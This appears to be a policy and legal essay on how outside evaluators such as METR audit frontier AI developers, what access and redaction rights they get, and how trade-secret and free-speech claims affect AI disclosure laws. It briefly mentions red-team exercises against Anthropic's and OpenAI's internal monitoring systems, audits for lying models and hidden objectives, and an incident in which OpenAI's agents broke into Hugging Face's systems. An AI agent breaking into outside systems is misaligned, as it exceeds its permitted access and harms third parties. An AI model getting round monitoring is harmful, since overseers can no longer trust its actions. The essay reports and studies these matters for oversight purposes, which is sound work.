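In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

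*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to two sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for strict control until at least October 5. One source added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic said the account did not fit all its work, because evaluators it already had a relationship with chose their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve entire reports. It normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose large cuts.

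Neither answer refutes the story, and Anthropic's partly confirms it. Its claim about established evaluators was also too generous. A week later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to small changes in wording and method. METR had by then been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year. The reviewers had started work under older terms and expected different ones in future.

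On October 15, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. It also said that evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require the removal of certain sensitive findings.

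METR has accepted widely varying terms even within one year. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the limits on one example, METR's investigation at OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the evaluators could see | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company report | Internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information | Remove or anonymize its own non-public facts; leave silently |
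| OpenAI and Hugging Face incident | Six days at OpenAI's offices; seven agreed questions; no queries to the main model involved | Remove any non-public information |
| Misalignment review, October 20 | The internal version of Anthropic's August report | Veto the review or remove any part |
| Research acceleration, November 5 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Remove any non-public information, which METR may disclose |

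A veto gives a developer more power than it needs to protect a secret. The developer can block a finding that contains no secret, and an evaluator who knows this may soften the draft in advance without outsiders noticing. Anthropic wants approval rights over new evaluators because they are the most likely to publish something sensitive by mistake. That is a fair concern, but a right to remove specific facts would address it. The public has also had the least chance to judge new evaluators' independence.

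A right to remove facts can be abused too. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A drafter could limit the damage with wording like this:

> The developer may, within ten days of receiving the draft, require the evaluator to remove a specific fact on a ground listed in this law. The developer may not alter or delay the evaluator's conclusions. The evaluator must state whether each removed fact was material and whether it would raise or lower a reader's estimate of the risk.

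### Keeping secrets with the evaluator

According to Reuters' sources, the companies worry that evaluators working in their offices might carry secrets to competitors. Reuters mentions two possible safeguards: having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Company observers make sense when evaluators handle files but less sense in interviews, because an engineer is unlikely to describe a safety problem frankly in front of a colleague who reports to the same boss. A contract could allow observers during file review and exclude them from interviews.

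The ban on working at two companies is reasonable for individuals but would be harmful if it covered whole organizations. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems for a project that METR published in March 2026. In October METR published a similar exercise that one of its employees carried out at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another safety group. Both teams found new vulnerabilities. An organization-wide ban would prevent an evaluator from running two such projects at once or producing anything like the four-company report, and the public would lose its best chance of comparing companies.

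An evaluator can limit which of its own employees see each client's secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits accidental leaks in conversation and how much any one employee could take to a new job.

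#### Attacks on the evaluator

An evaluator with records from several developers is as tempting a target as a regulator and will usually have a smaller security budget. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information got out, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

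It can afford to because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August. Smaller evaluators can't, and even a budget of that size doesn't guarantee safety against a foreign intelligence service.

As with a regulator, the simplest protection is for the evaluator to read the records on the developer's computers without keeping copies. But the developer can then see which files the evaluator opens, and may guess what it is about to criticize. The contract should therefore restrict the access logs to security staff, for use only in investigating a suspected leak. If the evaluator does take records away, the contract should set minimum security standards and require the evaluator to tell the developer promptly about any breach.

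### How much an evaluator has to see

Developers and evaluators usually argue about access as if more of it always helped the evaluator and hurt the company. Goyal and colleagues tested whether it always helps the evaluator. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each could look into the model it was auditing, how many questions it could ask, and how large it was, as a stand-in for computing power.

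| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure whether a model treats two groups differently | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and a larger auditor |
| Detect a developer that passes off the answer to one question as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | A deep look inside the model |
| Detect lies in a chatbot's replies | Four open language models | A look at one internal layer; further layers added little |

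When the researchers tested the lie detector on kinds of lies it had not trained on, deeper access did not always help, but a larger auditor still did.

For some tasks, an auditor could reach the same accuracy with less access by sending the model more queries. A developer worried about exposing its model's internals could therefore offer a fairness auditor unlimited queries instead, with little loss to either side. This would work poorly if the auditor suspected the developer of tampering with the answers, because access to the internals mattered most for detecting tampering. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

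These experiments differ greatly from a review like METR's. Two of the three used toy classifiers, and none measured the value of documents, incident logs or interviews, which METR relied on in November. Goyal and colleagues say their method could extend to documents and logs. For now, the practical lesson is to decide on the question before negotiating the access it requires. An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot lies doesn't need the recipe for its training data, so the developer has no reason to share it.

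Evaluators also need time. At Anthropic, two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, roughly 140 working days in total, while the three researchers at OpenAI had 18 working days between them. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

### Can an evaluator be independent if the company chose it?

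A developer that picks its own evaluator can choose a lenient one and drop any that causes trouble. Evaluators may also depend on developers financially, some more than others. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though it accepts model access and free usage from developers. Accenture has a weaker claim to independence. Its AI arm, Faculty, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic was paying the firm and had said in its announcement that evaluation should not work this way.

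METR depends on the companies for access. It wrote in the four-company report that its work relies on strong relationships with them, and that this influenced both the silent exit and its reluctance to fight over redactions. More donations wouldn't fix this, because METR would have nothing to evaluate if the companies stopped letting it in.

METR's published work is some evidence against capture. METR told the public that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November that the company had plausibly crossed a warning line it had said it was below. Anthropic invited METR back after the first criticism and gave it more access. But Anthropic has presented itself as the company that welcomes scrutiny, so shutting METR out would have been embarrassing. A developer with less of its reputation at stake might not have invited METR back.

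Cotra's remedy is for evaluators to publish their evidence, but the November redactions removed much of what other scientists would have needed to judge METR. When readers can check less of the evidence, they have to rely more on the evaluator, so secrecy makes the evaluator's independence more important.

Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that the way evaluators are selected matters a great deal. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay their own auditors. In an experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013, a randomly chosen group of plants had auditors assigned to them at random instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a plant met the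 pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment alone contributed. An inspector can also check a chimney reading by measuring again, but honest experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. And so few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models that there would be few evaluators to assign at random. The central fund would be easier to copy than random assignment. Large developers could pay into it in proportion to revenue, and a regulator could choose the evaluator and set the fee.

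### Standards, duties and pledges

Evaluators have tried to strengthen their bargaining position with developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that includes METR and the research nonprofit Transluce, published a voluntary standard called AEF-1 in late 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A shared minimum is useful because an evaluator who rejects bad terms alone will probably lose the job to a competitor who accepts them. But AEF-1 doesn't bind developers, who can still hire a firm that ignores it.

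Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, so those developers will not be able to withdraw quietly from scrutiny. The auditor's job is narrower than METR's, though. A company can follow its safety framework to the letter and still publish a risk report whose evidence does not support its conclusion, as METR found in May. The auditor's right to read unredacted documents also would not by itself have given METR the training data it used in November. A drafter who wants an audit to reach that far should also give the auditor access to the records behind each published claim.

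The federal commitment takes effect sooner but is voluntary. Anthropic says the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before it is settled what those controls must achieve. An auditor that signs in December would be wise to insist on a clause letting it ask for more access once the standards arrive.

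## Testing a disclosure rule against a trade-secret challenge in court

In the United States, a developer can ask a court to block a disclosure rule on three constitutional grounds. It can argue that publishing a trade secret takes its property without compensation, that the rule compels it to speak, or that the rule is too vague to tell anyone how much to reveal. Courts apply a different test to each argument, so a drafting choice that defeats one may not weaken another. For instance, a right to redact trade secrets largely answers the property claim but does little to answer the speech claim.

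### When publication takes property

The Fifth Amendment forbids federal and state governments from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts recognize two kinds of taking. In a per se taking, the government seizes property or ends the owner's right to keep others out, and it must pay regardless of its reasons. In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps the property but a rule reduces its value. Courts then weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the economic harm to the owner, how much the rule interferes with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose.

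The leading case on trade secrets is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell its pesticides. Congress later let the agency publish much of this data and use it when judging competitors' applications. The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. It then divided Monsanto's data by filing date, because the government had made different promises at different times.

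| When Monsanto filed the data | What the law promised | Was disclosure or use a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No explicit promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for data the company marked as trade secrets | Possibly, under certain conditions |
| After September 30, 1978 | Limited protection, on terms the company knew when it filed | No |

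The government had invited companies to rely on a promise of confidentiality only in the middle period. Justice O'Connor dissented in part, because she thought publishing the data filed before 1972 would also be a taking.

The Court also declined to block the disclosures, even those that might be takings, because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation afterwards. A developer could therefore prove that a disclosure rule takes its property and still be unable to stop the disclosure.

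The tobacco companies did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), where the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled for them against a Massachusetts disclosure law. The law required them to list the ingredients of every brand of cigarettes, snuff and chewing tobacco by relative amount, leaving out only tobacco, water and reconstituted tobacco sheet. The lists went to a state agency, but the state could publish them whenever this "could reduce risks to public health" (First Circuit, *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*). According to the case summary in Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the court accepted that protecting public health might be a compelling purpose, but found the law poorly tailored to it and any gains speculative compared with the enormous loss if the secrets became public. Massachusetts had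 also given the companies no substantial benefit in return.

*Reilly* is a weaker precedent than its result suggests. Holland & Knight (2004) points out that one judge agreed only with the lead opinion's result, reasoning that a single factor can be enough to establish a taking. The decision also doesn't bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois.

### Secrets older and newer than the law

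Under *Monsanto*, a developer's claim over information it created before a law passed depends on what the government had promised earlier. No state promised AI developers in 2023 that it would never ask about their training data. They had only the general protection of trade-secret law, and the Court held that one such law, the federal Trade Secrets Act, was not a promise to Monsanto. But Monsanto had already given its data to the government. An AI developer that has kept its methods secret is more like the cigarette makers, who had never given the state their recipes.

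For information created after the law, *Monsanto* favors the government, since a company that knows the terms and files anyway has a weak claim. *Reilly* limits this, because if permission to sell a lawful product counted as a benefit, a state could demand any secret by announcing the demand in advance. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it held that the right to sell raisins is not a special benefit that the government can offer in exchange for growers' property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about safety information on hazardous products.

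That distinction should help the drafters of frontier safety laws. A duty to explain how a model might help someone build a weapon, and what the developer has done about it, closely resembles the pesticide rule, much more than a duty to list the sources of a chatbot's training data does.

### What xAI said it would lose

AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, covers systems released since January 1, 2022 and makes no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a summary that it described as too general to reveal any secrets.

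xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that a model is only as good as its data, so rivals who learned xAI's sources would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. It gives the example of legal data. Many developers may collect material from the courts' own websites, while one that also uses a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, could train a better model. xAI also wanted to hide how much data it uses and how it cleans them, since the cleaning shows which data it thinks work best. It described its precautions at length: confidentiality agreements for all employees, storage in places that few people know about, and access that depends on an employee's role and expires with the project.

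The company said that consumers care how a model performs and that only competitors could use the details. It also had to argue that the law requires more than the general summary it had already posted, because if that summary was enough to comply, the law would not force it to reveal any secrets.

xAI claimed both kinds of taking. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of nobody who has ever won a per se claim over a trade secret. He considers the regulatory claim more orthodox. California can say that developers accept disclosure as the price of entering its market, but that is much less convincing for models released before the law existed, because their developers can no longer choose to stay out.

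This part of the argument differs from model to model. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, before Governor Newsom signed the bill that September. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, when it knew what the law would require. But xAI may have used a dataset it acquired in 2023 to train all four, so a court could not simply sort the secrets by model.

### Why the court refused to suspend the law

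On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against the company while the case continued. To get one, a company has to show, among other things, that it will probably win the case.

xAI did win on its right to sue. PPC Land (2026) reports that the judge saw a credible risk of enforcement, because xAI had complied only partly and the state would not rule out acting against it.

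#### How specific a trade-secret claim must be

Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claim too abstract. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, require a company to separate its secrets from what people in the field generally know. xAI conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" but argued that the differences matter. It did not allege that its datasets were unique or significantly larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

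The sentence "We use unusual sources and clean our data better than our rivals do" would fail this test. A claim with a better chance might read like this invented one:

> Since 2024 we have licensed repair records from two elevator manufacturers. Eleven employees know this. We have searched our competitors' papers and disclosures and found no sign that they use such records. In our tests, the records cut our model's errors on mechanical fault-finding by a third. Section 3111 requires us to name the source, and a competitor that knew it could license similar records within two months.

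A developer can ask the court to seal a statement like this, so it doesn't have to publish the secret to defend it. The last sentence of the claim matters as much as the others, because if the law would be satisfied by "industrial maintenance records licensed from third parties", the developer can comply without losing much. Other companies' behavior is also relevant. Loring (2026) argues in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that because OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without apparent difficulty, xAI has to explain why its situation is different.

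#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that make people say things as well as laws that stop them. A court first decides what kind of speech a disclosure rule compels, and that usually settles how hard the rule will be to defend:

- Strict scrutiny is the default for rules that dictate content. The state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, so it loses if a less restrictive rule would do.
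- Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980), applies to commercial speech. The rule must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985) and covers purely factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service. The duty must be reasonably related to a legitimate interest and must not be unduly burdensome.

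xAI asked for strict scrutiny. Judge Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably compels commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI models. He was tempted by *Zauderer* but chose *Central Hudson*, since the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Some accounts, including Loring's, say that he applied *Zauderer*. The passages of the order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he did not.

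The judge wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. But he also thought evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more than necessary. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim, though not the likelihood it needed, which left California in a much less secure position than headlines about its victory implied.

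#### Guessing how much to reveal

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires laws to give people fair warning of what they must do. xAI argued that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point" or specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, and that this forces a cautious company to reveal too much. The judge answered that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics, and that xAI had used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He left open whether the law treats data used in "training" differently from data used in "development".

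Vague wording can help a state defend a disclosure law against a property claim, but it also makes the law easier to challenge for vagueness. While it is unclear how much detail AB 2013 calls for, xAI will struggle to prove that the law requires it to disclose a trade secret, but can more easily argue that it cannot tell how to comply. New York's requirement that developers describe their safety procedures "in detail" is open to the same vagueness challenge. Drafters could let developers submit a proposed summary to the regulator for a binding ruling on whether it is detailed enough. A court could also use the ruling to see exactly what the rule requires the developer to reveal.

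### Where the case stands

The March ruling on AB 2013 was preliminary. Judge Bernal decided only that xAI had not shown that it would probably win, and he repeatedly called the early record insufficient. He or another court could still strike the law down.

xAI appealed on March 17, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law. Judge Bernal has paused his own proceedings in the meantime. In the appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors, and California replies that the company still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Ninth Circuit's judges heard the case on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power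 to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and developers still have to comply with the law.

The Knight Institute, which usually opposes government interference with speech, supports California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announces a brief arguing that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that spread accurate information about commercial products. CAIDP argues that the law also matters for safety, because removing certain data from training is probably the best safeguard against a model helping to build weapons, and outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a developer has done it. This argument slightly overstates what AB 2013 reveals, since the law requires developers to disclose whether and why they cleaned their data, but not how well the cleaning worked.

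### The climate ruling

Nine days before the xAI hearing, another panel of the same court decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California laws on climate disclosure. The panel hearing xAI's case must follow that decision unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court overturns it. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes a split result.

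| What companies had to disclose | Kind of speech | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Commercial | Valid under intermediate scrutiny |
| Emissions of suppliers, customers and others they don't control | Noncommercial | Invalid under strict scrutiny |
| Reports on the financial risks that climate change poses to them | Noncommercial | Invalid under strict scrutiny |

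The judges likened a company's figures for its own emissions to product warnings for investors, and credited studies that found emissions fell by roughly 7% to 8% when companies had to report them. The risk reports, by contrast, required companies to predict legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) says the court regarded these as subjective, value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject. This ruling was also preliminary, and one of the three judges dissented in part.

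The decision mostly weakens xAI's position, because the size and sources of a dataset are historical facts about a company's own product, much like its emissions. xAI's best reply is that emissions figures are relevant to investment, whereas a list of datasets may not be much use to customers. The decision is more of a threat to laws that require developers to assess the risks of their models.

### How the protections change the odds

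The table applies these cases to a rule requiring a safety framework or risk report. The entries are inferences from the cases, not rulings on frontier safety laws.

| Drafting choice | Effect on a property claim | Effect on a speech claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a summary instead of raw detail | Much weaker, because the developer must show that even the summary reveals a secret | Slightly weaker, because the burden is smaller |
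| Let developers redact trade secrets | Very weak, except in disputes over particular redactions | Little change |
| Have developers file in confidence with a regulator | Weak as long as the regulator keeps its promise | Weaker, because the company isn't made to address the public |
| Give advance notice and cover only later models | Weaker, but *Reilly* shows that notice may not be enough | No change |

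Hattingh expects California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to be safer from legal challenge than AB 2013, because they aim to prevent mass deaths and exempt trade secrets. This is convincing for property claims, since a developer that is allowed to remove its secrets before publication cannot easily argue that the state took them. It would have a case only if an official rejected a redaction, or if the notice explaining the redaction had to reveal the secret.

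Confidential filing protects the state from a trade-secret challenge only if the state keeps the filings confidential. By exempting incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public-records law, California has made a promise much like the one Congress made to pesticide companies in 1972. If a later legislature published the old filings, developers could argue that they should be treated like the data in *Monsanto* that was submitted under the 1972 promise. A drafter who might want to release filings after, say, three years should put that in the first version of the law, so that developers can take it into account before they file.

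Confidentiality also helps defend a disclosure rule against a First Amendment challenge. Judge Bernal relied on *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision that distinguishes laws requiring a company to address the public from laws requiring it to report to the government. But reporting to an agency is not enough by itself. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), social media companies had to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism to California's Attorney General, who would then have published the reports. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment.

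### Why safety rules could still fall

Opponents of a frontier safety law would do best to challenge it as compelled opinion rather than on trade-secret grounds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish catastrophic-risk thresholds and summaries, which are forecasts about events that have never happened and on which experts and politicians disagree. In *Sanchez*, the judges objected to a law that made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question", and a developer could raise the same objection to being asked whether its next model might help kill more than 50 people. Redaction would not resolve this objection, because the developer objects to having to express a view at all.

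If a court accepted that argument, it would apply strict scrutiny and ask whether California had a less restrictive way to protect the public. The judges in *Sanchez* suggested encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly. Frontier developers already publish a good deal voluntarily, and a state could regulate dangerous models directly. SB 53 also has a confidential channel to a state agency. This channel is the best protection the law's private filings have against a legal challenge, but a challenger could also cite it as proof that publication is unnecessary.

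California has good replies. Most of a framework states facts about what the company does, such as which tests it runs and who approves a release. A transparency report comes with a product for sale, so it looks more like a product warning than a climate forecast does. SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds and does not require it to agree that catastrophe is likely. The legislature also found that voluntary reporting was inconsistent, the sort of evidence that was missing for parts of the climate laws.

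These replies are strongest for procedures, test results and incident counts, and weakest for the developer's overall judgment of how dangerous its model is. A law that made developers publish a full risk report, including its arguments and forecasts, would be more vulnerable to challenge than SB 53. New York's law might be easier to defend, because the federal appeals court there has applied *Zauderer* to disclosures unrelated to deceptive advertising, such as labels on lamps containing mercury in 2001.

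A drafter can reduce the risk by putting facts and judgments in separate sections. One section would require the developer to publish its procedures, the tests it ran, the scores, the number of incidents and whether an outside evaluator took part. The other would require the developer to send its own risk estimate to the regulator, or to an evaluator free to publish a separate opinion. The law should include a clause that keeps each section in force if a court strikes down the other. In *Sanchez*, the judges left the trial court to decide on remand whether California's emissions law can survive without the part on suppliers and customers. If it can't, companies may no longer have to report even the figures that the judges found California could probably require.
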